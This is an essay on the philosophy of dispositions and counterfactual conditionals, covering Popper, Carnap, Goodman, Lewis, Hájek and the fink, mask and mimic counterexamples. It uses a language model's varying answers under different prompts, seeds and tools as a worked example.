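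"Dissolves" leads to another circle. To show that a lump has dissolved, a chemist recovers some material from the water and identifies it as the same substance. To do so, she has to check, among other properties, whether the material is again soluble in water.

The weak point seems to be step 4. A chemist can identify water without dissolving anything in it, for example by measuring its freezing point and density. Popper allows that one may define water as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. But "hydrogen", "oxygen" and "freezes" are also dispositional, and somebody will ask how to test for those. The argument therefore also needs Popper's premise that tests are never conclusive and that scientists would never accept a rule telling them to stop testing at certain basic words. Without such a rule, no fixed order of introducing terms can end the process, and we either return to a word we have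 already used or continue forever.

Even if the problem of the burnt match were solved, the definition of "soluble" would still be circular. In the appendix Popper lets his opponent use the word "necessarily", so that untested things no longer satisfy the definition by default. The definition then reads roughly as follows: a thing is soluble in water if and only if it necessarily disappears when put into water, and evaporating the water necessarily leaves a substance that is soluble in water. This is circular because it uses "soluble in water" to define the same term. Popper is criticizing *operationalism*, the doctrine that scientists should define their terms by experimental procedures. He finds its definition of length circular too. Measuring a length accurately requires correcting for temperature, since rulers expand when they get warm, and the usual way to measure temperature involves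 measuring a length, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer.

Judging from Muguerza's *Tres fronteras de la ciencia*, Carnap's published reply addressed a different dispute. Popper had reproached Carnap for more than thirty years for treating "is it scientific?" and "is it meaningful?" as one question. Carnap answered in the Schilpp volume that Popper was the one confusing the two. Muguerza remarks that the debate had nearly become a dialogue of the deaf.

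Carnap's 1936 work suggests an answer to the circle. Popper reports that in 1932 Carnap still held that sentences recording observations need no confirmation, but he soon revised that view. By 1936 he thought that accepting any factual sentence was partly a matter of convention, so scientists can choose a starting point and reopen the choice later. A chemist explaining "soluble" may take "water" for granted today and test the water tomorrow, so stopping there for now doesn't require a rule for where to stop permanently. Reduction sentences are also only partial definitions, and Carnap had admitted that they do not eliminate "soluble". Several of them connecting "soluble", "water" and "dissolved" make up a small theory, and a theory may connect its terms in a circle without harm. The circle rules out translating "soluble" into purely observational words, but it does not show that Carnap's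 sentence about solubility is useless. Mellor (2000), in *The semantics and ontology of dispositions*, brings reduction sentences back to meet objections to simpler conditionals.

### Undefined terms

Popper says that the problem of how to define "soluble" cannot be solved, and that nobody need regret this. A definition only replaces one word with others, and sooner or later we reach undefined words. Their meaning depends on how scientists use them in theories and on what scientists do in the laboratory. That meaning is only precariously fixed and may change. The same is true of defined words, because their meaning depends on the undefined ones.

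Suppose a chemist conjectures that sugar dissolves in water at room temperature. She puts a white lump into a glass of clear liquid, and it stays solid. The conjecture, "this is sugar" and "this is water" cannot all be true. According to Popper, a person who rejects the result of an experiment has to put forward a contrary claim and explain how to test it. If the chemist blames the liquid, she should say what she thinks it is, perhaps a saturated solution, and evaporate some of it to see what remains. Popper criticised Neurath, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, for allowing scientists to delete inconvenient observation reports. Neurath gave no rules for doing so, and Popper objected that without them anyone could defend any theory.

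This is a good description of how people behave when a test goes wrong, and it needs no definition of "soluble". It is less satisfying as an account of what "soluble" means when applied to Zucky, which burned before anybody could test it. Popper would probably have found that question uninteresting, since he wrote in a 1968 note that theories and their truth are all-important, whereas words and their meaning are unimportant. But the statement that Zucky was soluble is surely either true or false, and it is reasonable to ask what makes it so.

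### What remains of the distinction

If "wooden", "round" and "dissolved" are all dispositional, there seems little point in calling solubility a disposition, because a word that applies to everything is usually uninformative. Popper accepts part of this objection, since he thinks it is a mistake to try to separate dispositional predicates from non-dispositional ones. He keeps only differences of degree, which could be enough to make "dispositional" a useful word, just as "tall" is useful even though everybody has some height.

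Height has a scale, but Popper provides none for dispositions. He suggests that more dispositional words are also more abstract. In the essay on Carnap, he even says that for the scientist all predicates are "equally dispositional, i.e. open to doubt, and to tests". But being open to doubt is different from describing what a thing would do. One can doubt the statement "There was a thunderstorm here last night" and test it by looking for puddles and asking the neighbours, yet it hardly describes a disposition.

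Popper's advice to ask what tests we would use has a related problem. A patient who asks whether a bone is broken wants to know whether it is in two pieces. The doctor tests for this by seeing whether the bone moves, but the movement is only evidence of the break. Popper severely criticized people who defined words by tests, so it is a little odd that he uses tests to show what kind of word "broken" is. He could reply that the pieces count as two only because they would separate, so the meaning of "broken" does involve behaviour.

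The philosopher Hugh Mellor made a similar case for triangularity, which seems a clear example of a categorical property. If somebody correctly counted the corners of a triangular thing, they would get the answer three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument leaves us to accept either that every property is a disposition or that a property can imply a "would" statement without being a disposition. The second option seems better, because it allows Popper to be right about how much ordinary words imply without making a triangle's shape the same sort of thing as a glass's fragility.

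"Dispositional" and "categorical" may also classify descriptions more than properties. A review of Mumford's book on dispositions, *Stephen Mumford. Dispositions* (2005), credits him and several earlier philosophers with stressing that classifying descriptions is separate from classifying properties. *The Identity Theory* describes a view on which we call a property dispositional when it seems hidden from perception and categorical when it seems in plain sight. Popper could accept this view and add that what seems in plain sight depends on what one learned as a child.

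Even if "soluble" and "dissolved" are both dispositional in Popper's sense, they still differ as a disposition differs from its manifestation. Zucky was soluble and never dissolved, but nothing can have dissolved without at some time dissolving. "Dissolved" may imply a great deal about what would happen if the water evaporated, but it also means that an event has occurred, which "soluble" does not. To explain how "soluble" can be true of something that has never dissolved, one needs some account of "would".

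### The moa

Popper says that, despite trying hard, he never understood what the problem of counterfactual conditionals was supposed to be. He still offered an account of them, based on the difference between a law of nature and a statement that happens to be true everywhere.

The moa was a bird that lived in New Zealand and is now extinct. Popper asks us to suppose that moas never lived anywhere else in the universe and never will. Suppose also that a moa could easily live for sixty years in good conditions, but that conditions in New Zealand were poor, perhaps because of a virus, and no moa reached fifty. Then "all moas die before the age of fifty" is true of every moa that ever exists. But it is not a law of nature, because a moa without the virus could have lived longer.

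Popper had earlier described laws of nature only as true universal statements. William Kneale, a British philosopher, objected in 1949 that a law must be stronger than that, and Popper uses the moa example to concede the point. A law also rules things out. Popper compares laws to the rules of musical composition, which forbid a classical minuet with four beats to the bar but don't forbid one in G flat minor, even though it may well be that nobody ever writes one.

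To define this kind of necessity, Popper separates the laws of a world from its *initial conditions*, which are particular facts such as the masses of the planets or the presence of a virus. A statement is naturally necessary if it follows from something that is true in every world with our laws, whatever that world's initial conditions. "All moas die before fifty" is not naturally necessary, because some of these worlds contain moas and no virus.

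Popper calls the class of naturally necessary statements N, and uses it to define a stronger "if". With ∈ for "belongs to":

A →N B is true if and only if (A ⊃ B) ∈ N

The new conditional is true only if the material conditional is true in all worlds that share our laws, not just in ours. The table compares the two conditionals in some cases where the material conditional is true.

| | A ⊃ B | A →N B |
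|---|---|---|
| If this lump of sugar goes into plenty of fresh warm water, it dissolves (it never does go in) | true | true |
| If this wooden match goes into water, it dissolves (it never does go in) | true | **false** |
| If this bird is a moa, it dies before fifty | true | **false** |
| If anybody looks at the centre of the sun, they see a flower-pot there | true | true |

Carnap's original definition lacked the first two rows. With them, a match no longer counts as soluble merely because it stayed dry, since in some world with our laws somebody drops a match into water and it stays solid.

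Popper uses the example of a flower-pot in the sun against philosophers who want to translate statements about objects into statements about what people would see. On their translation, "there is a flower-pot at the centre of the sun" means that anyone who looked there would see one. The laws of nature prevent anybody from looking there, so the "if" part is false in every world that has our laws, and the conditional is true whatever its "then" part says. The translation therefore implies that there is a flower-pot in the sun. Such "would" statements are useless where the laws rule out the stimulus condition, and Carnap had excluded physically impossible tests for much the same reason.

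A more common difficulty is that people leave relevant facts unsaid. "If you had touched the wire, you would have got a shock" may be true because the wire was live. But no law requires that wire to be live, so in some worlds with our laws a person touches it when it is dead and feels nothing. Popper's conditional is then false, although the original statement was true. We can repair it by adding the missing facts to the "if" part, as Popper does with temperature and pressure for a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. This works well in chemistry, but in ordinary life nobody could list everything that has to stay the same, and the definition doesn't specify what belongs on the list.

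The definition also mentions laws to explain what is lawlike, since "worlds that differ only in initial conditions" means worlds with the same laws. Popper grants this but replies that the idea of varying the initial conditions is clear enough in itself. We can imagine the planets further from the sun, for example. In 1949 he had tried to do without imagined worlds by supposing that all physically possible initial conditions occur at some place and time in our own world. He later called this clumsy, because it requires that moas somewhere live in ideal conditions. By 1968 he had lost interest in the definition and doubted that anyone could define "necessary" without using some related word, though he still thought the idea of natural necessity made sense.

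On Popper's account, nobody can ever establish that a statement is naturally necessary, but people can sometimes show that it is not by finding conditions in which it fails. A biologist who raised a moa to the age of fifty-five on a virus-free island would have refuted the supposed law about moas. Similarly, "This model never gives a correct proof" could be true of every conversation anyone ever has with a language model, but only because of the prompts people happened to use. An evaluator who suspects this can try to bring about a correct proof under better conditions.

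### Propensities

Laws like these hold without exception, but a die lands on six only some of the time. Popper says that the probability of a six is a conjecture about the world, specifically about the possibilities in a situation such as an experimental set-up, and not a measure of how strongly somebody expects a six. A rational gambler tries to estimate the actual odds in the set-up. His beliefs are about those odds, which are distinct from how firmly he holds the beliefs.

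Popper called such probabilities *propensities*, and he developed the theory in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), which he wrote in the 1950s but did not publish for some twenty-five years. The theory applies to single events as well as to long series. If an engineer builds a dice-throwing machine, uses it once and melts it down, that throw still had a definite chance of being a six. The machine had this propensity even though it never made a long series of throws, just as a lump that never gets wet is still soluble.

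However, solubility seems to belong to the lump, whereas a propensity belongs to the whole arrangement. For a die, that includes the cup, the table, how it is thrown and gravity. A die with a lead weight hidden behind the one shows a six more often than a fair die would when thrown on a table. If it sinks slowly through syrup, it may turn over and show a six nearly every time, and in an orbiting spacecraft it doesn't land at all. The die is the same in each case, so it has no single probability of showing a six.

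People can test a claim about a propensity by repeating the set-up. If the probability of a six is 1/6, then 600 throws should give about 100 sixes, with a standard deviation of about nine. A fair die could produce 160 sixes, so that result would not strictly contradict the claim, but it is so improbable that almost anyone would reject the claim. As the number of throws grows, the proportion of sixes becomes more likely to be close to the true probability.

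This suits language models, whose answers vary from run to run, better than a simple "would" does. "The model proves it 30 per cent of the time" makes sense as a statement about the weights together with the prompt, the sampling method and the tools. If an evaluator changes the sampling method, the figure may change while the weights stay the same. (Evaluators who speak of propensity evaluations use the word in a different sense.)

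The object still contributes to the result. If somebody throws two dice the same way onto the same table many times, and one shows far more sixes, the difference must come from the dice. Similarly, if two models get the same prompt, tools and number of attempts, and one reliably does better, the difference comes from the models. But these differences depend on the conditions. The two dice would behave alike in orbit, and another prompt might make the other model do better.

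## What makes a "would" statement true

Popper did not specify which unstated facts people should add to the "if" part of a "would" statement. "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals", a 1947 paper by Nelson Goodman, had already shown how hard it is to specify them. Goodman later reprinted the paper in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*.

### Goodman's match

Goodman considers a match that nobody strikes. It is dry and well made and has plenty of oxygen around it, so most people would agree that if someone had struck it, it would have lit. Striking the match is enough to light it given the dryness, the oxygen and the laws of chemistry, though not by itself. This suggests that a "would" statement is true if its "then" part follows from its "if" part, the laws of nature and some true statements about the circumstances.

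We cannot use all the true statements. One of them is that nobody struck the match, which contradicts the supposition that somebody did. Another is that the match did not light. That one is logically compatible with striking it, since people often strike matches that fail to light, but it causes trouble:

1. Suppose that someone struck the match.
2. Keep the facts that it was well made, that there was enough oxygen and that it did not light.
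3. It is a law that a dry, well-made match lights if someone strikes it in enough oxygen.
4. Therefore the match was not dry.

So "if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry" passes the test as well as the original statement does, though nobody believes it. We reach it by keeping the fact that the match stayed unlit and giving up its dryness, the reverse of what we did in the original reasoning.

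It seems obvious that we should keep the dryness, because the match would still have been dry if someone had struck it, whereas it would not have stayed unlit. Goodman called a fact *cotenable* with a supposition if it is not the case that the fact would have been false had the supposition been true. But then, to find out whether the match would have lit if struck, we first need to know whether it would still have been dry. That is another "would" statement, with its own list of cotenable facts, so the explanation is circular. The facts must also be cotenable together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room is dark, and it is also true that either the room is not dark or nobody struck the match. Each fact is compatible with someone's having struck the match, but together they imply that nobody did.

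Step 3 has to be a law, not just a generalization that happens to be true. Goodman supposes that everything in his pocket on VE Day was silver. It doesn't follow that if a certain copper penny had been in his pocket that day, it would have been silver. Popper's idea of natural necessity marks the same difference, but Goodman saw no obvious way to identify laws except as the generalizations that support "would" statements. Using laws to explain "would" statements therefore risked a second circle.

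### The most similar worlds

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) compare *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have been, instead of listing the facts to keep. Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* begins with "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". He takes this to mean that kangaroos topple over in any world where they have no tails but which is otherwise as similar to ours as that change allows.

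A > C means "if A were the case, C would be the case", and an A-world is a world where A is true.

- Stalnaker: A > C is true if and only if C is true in the A-world most similar to ours.
- Lewis: A > C is true if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is false.

Both add that A > C is true if A is impossible. Here is Goodman's match again, with just three worlds:

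| World | Someone strikes the match | The match is dry | The match lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | no | yes | no |
| u | yes | yes | yes |
| v | yes | no | no |

Assume that u is more similar to our world than v is. Then "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit" is true, because the match lights in u. "If someone had struck the match and it had been wet, it would have lit" is false, because the only world to consider is v, where the match doesn't light. So a true "would" statement can become false when we add to its "if" part. This never happens with a material conditional, or with Popper's conditional, which requires the "then" part to hold in every A-world that shares our laws. World v shares our laws, so Popper would have to add to the "if" part that the match was dry before he could call the original statement true.

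Counting differences doesn't explain why u is more similar to our world than v, because each differs from ours in two of the three columns. Someone who cared most about the match staying unlit might choose v, and would then have to say that if the match had been struck, it would not have been dry. So Goodman's question of which facts to keep has become a question of which similarities matter most.

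Lewis admitted that similarity is vague but considered this an advantage, because "would" statements are vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be reasonable, depending on whether the conversation is about Caesar's ruthlessness or his weapons.

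Sometimes, though, people have a firm opinion and overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Kit Fine raised such a case in 1975. Suppose that President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, that he never pressed it, and that there is never a nuclear war. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been one. Yet a world where he presses the button and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins. In 1979 Lewis responded by ranking the similarities:

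1. Above all, avoid large and widespread violations of our laws.
2. Then make the region of space and time that matches our world *exactly* as large as possible.
3. Then avoid even small, local violations of our laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

The world where the wire fails needs an extra small violation of law. Even with that violation, it is only approximately similar to ours, because Nixon still remembers pressing the button and his fingerprint is still on it. World u also ranks as closer to ours than v, because u can match ours exactly until just before someone strikes the match, whereas in v something must also have made the match wet.

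The ranking has odd results elsewhere. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, considers someone who did not click his fingers at all last year. Lewis's ranking implies that if he had clicked them at some time during the year, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve, which nobody would think. This is because the later the click, the longer his world matches ours exactly. In another case, due to Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. A friend tells you that if you had bet, you would have won. The friend is keeping fixed how the coin landed, even though it landed after the moment when you would have bet. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. He had chosen the ranking to fit the answers people already give, so it is not much help where they have no firm answer.

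### "Would" and "might"

Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one most similar A-world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains Lewis's objection with the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. A world where both were French seems as similar to ours as a world where both were Italian. Lewis therefore counts both "If they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "If they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French" as false. Stalnaker later let the choice between tied worlds be arbitrary, and treated a statement as neither true nor false if its truth depends on the choice.

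Even if it is false that Bizet *would* have been Italian, he *might* have been. Lewis defined "might" in terms of "would":

"If A were true, C might be true" means "it is not true that if A were true, C would be false".

When several A-worlds tie as most similar, "would" then requires C to be true in all of them, and "might" requires it to be true in at least one. So "it would land heads" and "it might not land heads" cannot both be true of an untossed coin. This agrees with how people talk, since it sounds contradictory to say that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it but might land tails.

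### A process that succeeds 95 times in 100

Suppose that a process succeeds 95 times in 100, each attempt is independent of the others, and today nobody starts it. Would it have succeeded if someone had? It might have failed, so by Lewis's definition of "might" it is false that it would have succeeded. This may seem too strict, and one could propose that a chance of 95 per cent or more is enough for "would". Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, gives an argument against any such threshold. With these numbers it goes as follows:

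1. If someone ran the process 100 times, the first run would have a 95 per cent chance of success. By the proposal, it would succeed.
2. The same is true of the second run, the third and so on up to the hundredth.
3. If A > B and A > C are both true, then A > (B and C) is true. So all 100 runs would succeed.
4. But the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The chance of at least one failure is about 99.4 per cent, so by the proposal at least one run would fail.
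5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

Raising the threshold doesn't help. For any threshold t below 1, we can pick a process whose chance of success p is between t and 1, and run it enough times that the chance of at least one failure, 1 − pⁿ, is also greater than t. Hájek uses a coin with a 99.9999 per cent chance of heads and imagines 100 million tosses. We have to give up either the threshold or the rule in step 3, which philosophers call *agglomeration*. Hájek gives up the threshold, because the rule only lets us combine two things that would both happen.

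Hájek concludes that most "would" statements people make are false. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of passing through the floor instead of breaking. So it might not break, and it is false that it would break if you dropped it. Deterministic physics would not make such statements true either. Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who points out that "if you had tossed the coin" doesn't specify how you would have tossed it. Deterministic laws yield a definite result only from an exact description of the toss.

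Hájek uses conditional chance instead of similarity. A > C is true if and only if the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before the time A is about. He also allows statements that include a probability, such as "if someone had started the process, it would have succeeded with probability 0.95", which are true when the conditional chance has that value. He compares "the plate would break" to "France is hexagonal", which is false but close enough to the truth for most purposes.

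### Replies to Hájek

Lewis had already tried to deal with freak events by saying that a remarkable coincidence makes a world less similar to ours, even if it breaks no law. Hájek replies that this leads to the gambler's fallacy. If 20 heads in a row would be a remarkable coincidence and 19 would not, then a fair coin that had landed heads 19 times would have to land tails next.

Karen Lewis argues that "it would break" is true in ordinary talk about dropping a plate because the context makes freak quantum events in which the plate doesn't break irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics challenge her with the statement that there would be some chance of the plate not breaking. If this statement is false in ordinary contexts, her view contradicts physics, but if it is true, it seems to imply that the plate might not break.

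H. Orri Stefánsson accepts that the plate would break even though it might not. On his view, there are basic facts about what would have happened, including how an untossed coin would have landed, and we say "might" only because we don't know them. Hájek replies in *Contra counterfactism* and elsewhere that such facts would depend on nothing else in the world, and that there would have to be one for every supposition anyone could make. Alexander Kocurek thinks Hájek's argument shows only that these statements are unsettled, not that they are false. Hannes Leitgeb keeps a threshold below 1 and gives up agglomeration.

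Perhaps the best reply to Hájek is that his view seems to rule out nearly all knowledge of the future. In *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, Boylan imagines seeing a plate slip from someone's hand without seeing which hand it was. You know that the plate will smash, so you know that either it did not fall from the left hand or it will smash. Since it may have fallen from the left hand, you also know that *if* it fell from the left hand, it will smash. But if a tiny chance that the plate won't smash makes "it would smash" false, it seems to make this "if" statement false too, and nobody can know something false. It follows that you never knew the plate would smash, and the same argument applies to nearly everything else we think we know about the future. Boylan thinks losing all this knowledge is much worse than giving up some "would" statements, and I think most people would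 agree.

However, this reply helps little with the process that fails 5 times in 100. Nobody claims to *know* that its next run will succeed. A failure would be unremarkable, but it would matter to someone who relied on the process. Stefánsson could say that the process would have succeeded, but only as a guess, and Leitgeb could say so if a probability of 95 per cent counts as high enough. Everyone in the dispute can accept that it would have succeeded with a probability of 95 per cent.

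### One language model, several answers

The developer of the language model described earlier withdrew it before anyone asked it for a certain proof about prime numbers. Would the model have given a correct proof if someone had asked? Suppose an evaluator still has the weights and asks for the proof in several ways, many times each.

The software that draws each fragment of text usually gets its random numbers by calculation from a starting number, the *random seed*. If the weights, prompt, settings and seed are all the same, the model produces the same text again, provided that the computer does the arithmetic in exactly the same way. The evaluator's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

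| What the "if" part specifies | Would the proof be correct? |
|---|---|
| Plain request, no tools, any seed | with probability 95% |
| Plain request, no tools, seed 7 | yes |
| Plain request, no tools, seed 12 | no |
| Request for a proof in two sentences, no tools, any seed | with probability 40% |
| Plain request, proof-checking software, any seed | with probability 99% |

The weights are the same in every row. Two people could agree about the whole table and still disagree about whether the model "would answer correctly", because one is thinking of the second row and the other is thinking of the fourth. The statement is incomplete until they specify the wording, the tools and either a seed or the software's method for selecting one.

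The first row illustrates Edgington's point. The request and the seed together determine the answer, but "if someone had made a plain request" does not specify a seed. "If someone had asked" doesn't specify the wording either. If 70 per cent of users would have made the plain request and 30 per cent would have asked for two sentences, all without tools, the probability of a correct proof is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 78.5 per cent. A different mix of users would give a different probability.

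Some philosophers and computer scientists avoid similarity in cases like this. They model which variables depend on which, set one to a new value, and work out what changes as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach interventionist semantics. It suits a language model because an evaluator can change the prompt while keeping the seed and tools the same, whereas nobody can go back and strike the match in Goodman's example.

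The evaluator must still decide which facts to hold fixed. Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence proof, the software happens to use seed 12, and the proof is wrong. A colleague says that a plain request would have worked. If we hold the seed fixed, as Morgenbesser's friend did with the way the coin landed, the colleague is mistaken, because the table has a "no" for a plain request with seed 12. If we let the software choose a new seed, a plain request would have had a 95 per cent chance of working. The 95 per cent figure is more useful to someone deciding how to word the next request, because they have no reason to care about seed 12.

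## When the conditional and the disposition come apart

With some account of "would" available, it is natural to go back to "soluble" and try the definition that Carnap did not consider in 1936: a thing is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if it went into water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Goodman and Quine all accepted definitions of this kind. The general form is the *simple conditional analysis*:

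At time t, x is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if x would respond with r if it underwent s at t.

This gives the right answer about both Zucky and the burnt match. But "if and only if" means both that anything with the disposition would give the response and that anything that would give the response has the disposition. Philosophers have found counterexamples to both claims.

### Martin's wire

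The best-known counterexamples come from C. B. Martin, who published them in 1994, long after they had begun to circulate by word of mouth. Say that a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire connected to a machine, the *electro-fink*, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. If a conductor touched the wire, current would flow, but nothing is touching it now, so it is dead. The conditional is true although the wire lacks the disposition, so the analysis fails from right to left.

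The machine also has a reverse setting, in which the wire is live and the machine makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire has the disposition, but the "would" statement is false, so the analysis fails from left to right. Philosophers call anything that adds or removes a disposition in this way a *fink*.

One might object to the word "instantly". If the machine takes even a moment to cut the current in the live wire, some current flows first, and the "would" statement is true. If it takes no time at all, the example is so unlike ordinary experience that our opinions about it may not be worth much. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, answers that many manifestations take time and can be interrupted partway. Electrocuting a person, for instance, takes a certain current for a certain period. If the disposition is to electrocute whoever touches the wire, the machine only has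 to cut the current before that period ends, which an ordinary circuit breaker can do.

### Packing, antidotes and angels

A fink changes the object, but Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, describes a fragile glass cup that stays as it is. When such a cup shatters, a few molecular bonds break, then the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. A packing company puts a support inside the cup that prevents it from deforming. The packed cup would not break if someone hit it, but it is still fragile, which is why the company packed it, so the analysis again fails from left to right.

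Johnston calls this *masking*. Alexander Bird, who published similar cases in 1998, calls them *antidotes*, because a person who swallows poison with its antidote survives even though the poison is still poisonous. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, recounts Bird's example of a uranium pile that is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction above a certain mass. When radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lowers boron rods into the pile to absorb the radiation.

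Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, distinguish masks from finks by imagining a fireplace fire that would burn the house down if it got too hot. If a heat detector sets off a sprinkler, the fire dies down and loses its power to destroy the house, so the sprinkler is a fink. If the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace, the fire burns as fiercely as before but cannot spread, so the plates are a mask.

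Something other than the disposition can also produce the expected response. In another of Johnston's cases, an angel has decided to shatter a gold chalice if anyone drops it. The chalice would shatter if someone dropped it, but gold is not fragile. Handfield and Bird give an example without an angel, in which a grenade with a sensitive detonator is attached to an iron pot. The angel and the grenade are *mimics*. They make the analysis fail from right to left, because the conditional is true but the object lacks the disposition.

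| Case | Has the disposition | Would give the response | Direction that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire, electro-fink | no | yes | right to left |
| Live wire, electro-fink in reverse | yes | no | left to right |
| Fragile cup with packing | yes | no | left to right |
| Gold chalice and angel | no | yes | right to left |

Some of these examples are far-fetched, but Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, thinks ordinary glasses refute the analysis too. Suppose a glass has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when hit, but someone hits it and it survives. It is then false that the glass would break if hit, yet it was fragile and survived by luck. Or suppose the glass has one small strong spot. A blow might land there, so it is false that the glass would break if hit.

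The usual first fix, adding "other things being equal" to the conditional, is hard to make precise because we have to specify which other things. If they include whatever might stop the glass from breaking, the definition is met by anything that would break unless it didn't, and that includes objects that aren't fragile, such as an anvil.

### Whether the cases are counterexamples

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by disputing the answers under "Has the disposition" in the table. On their view, the packed cup is disposed to break when someone hits it *without the packing*, and the matching "would" statement is true, but the cup is not disposed to break when someone hits it. Hájek makes a similar argument about finks. He agrees that the wire on the reverse setting is live, but denies that it is "disposed to conduct when touched", a phrase he says nobody uses outside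 philosophy.

In Lewis's reply, a sorcerer is fond of a certain fragile glass. He does nothing to it, but if anyone ever hits it, he will at once cast a spell that makes it sturdy. The glass is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line, which are disposed to break when hit. Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is also disposed to break when hit, even though it would not break.

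Hájek rejects the premise about duplicates. He says that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He is right that "disposed to" can be a claim about a thing in its surroundings, though many people would prefer to say that the match in the vacuum is just as flammable and merely lacks oxygen. The defenders' more specific phrases at least make it clear which claim someone is making.

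### Lewis's repair

Lewis assumes that a fragile glass has some property that would help to cause its breaking, such as the way its molecules hold together. He calls this the *causal basis* of its fragility. The sorcerer would save the glass by removing the causal basis, so Lewis asks what would happen if the glass kept it:

At time t, x is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t and there is some later time t′ such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, s and x's having B would together be an *x-complete* cause of x's responding with r.

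An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing shares with all its exact duplicates, whatever their surroundings. An x-complete cause includes everything about x itself that contributes to the result, though it may leave out things around x.

The live wire on the reverse setting correctly comes out as live. It has free electrons, and if a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept them for long enough, current would flow. It is also true that if a conductor touched the wire, the wire would lose them. These statements are compatible because, as with Goodman's match, adding a condition to the "if" part can change what would follow.

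Lewis needs the causal clause to count the dead wire as dead. Without it, B could be the wire's colour, because the machine would make current flow if a conductor touched the wire and the wire stayed copper-coloured. Requiring B to be just any cause would not be enough, since the wire might already have one of two properties that conduction requires and would get the other from the machine. The property it already has would be a cause of the current, but not an x-complete one, so the wire still counts as dead.

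The case of Willie shows why B has to be intrinsic. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very large, strong brother who is willing to fight. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will regret it because of his brother, so it is the brother who is dangerous, not Willie.

Lewis points out that a glass whose intrinsic character stayed the same when it was hit would not bend or vibrate at all, so it could not break. We therefore can't shorten the definition to say that a glass is fragile if it would break if it were hit and kept the same intrinsic character.

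Lewis's repair doesn't work for masks. The packed cup keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and for as long afterwards as one likes, and it still doesn't break. Requiring the cup to keep B makes no difference, because the packing doesn't remove B. By Lewis's definition, then, the packed cup is not disposed to break when someone hits it. Bird made this objection in 1998, and Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the repair deals with finks but not with masks.

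Lewis anticipated this problem. He suggested that a poison is a substance disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*, and that this description and talk of masks might be just two ways of describing the same facts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply conflicts with what he said about the sorcerer. An exact duplicate of the packed cup, standing unpacked on a shelf, is disposed to break when someone hits it. If duplicates have the same dispositions, the packed cup has that disposition too, so Lewis cannot save his definition by denying it.

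Mimics cause a similar difficulty. In an example that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when anything hits it, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The structure that produces the sound stays in place and helps cause the breaking, so the dish qualifies as disposed to end up broken. Lewis accepts this, but adds that "fragile" seems to require breaking by a direct and standard process, whereas "lethal" does not, since HIV kills people by weakening their defences against other infections. That is a fair point about the two words, but it means we must rely on what we already know about each word for much of what we wanted from a definition.

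### Counting the cases

Lewis still tries to decide the matter with one "would" statement. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, use many:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

A *C-case* is a scenario in which C occurs and every factor that could affect the outcome is fixed. If C is a blow to a cup, one C-case might be a steel hammer hitting the rim with a certain force, at room temperature, with no packing around the cup. What proportion of C-cases is suitable depends partly on the conversation.

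On this proposal, the packed cup is disposed to break because it would break in the many cases where it has no packing. The chalice isn't, because few cases include a hostile angel. One strong spot on a glass no longer matters much. The proposal also explains how a wine glass can be more fragile than a mug, since the wine glass would break in a greater proportion of cases. A single "would" statement can't explain this because it has no degrees.

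However, the proportion depends on how we measure the cases. Suppose that the C-cases are falls onto a stone floor from any height up to two metres, and that a certain cup breaks if it falls more than half a metre. Heights above half a metre make up three quarters of the range, so the cup breaks in 75 per cent of the cases. But we could also measure the same falls by the speed at which the cup lands. Without air resistance, a cup that falls from height h lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 6.3 metres a second from two metres, and half that from half a metre. The cup breaks over the upper half of the range of speeds, or in 50 per cent of the cases. If the suitable proportion is 60 per cent, the cup is fragile when we measure by height but not when we measure by speed.

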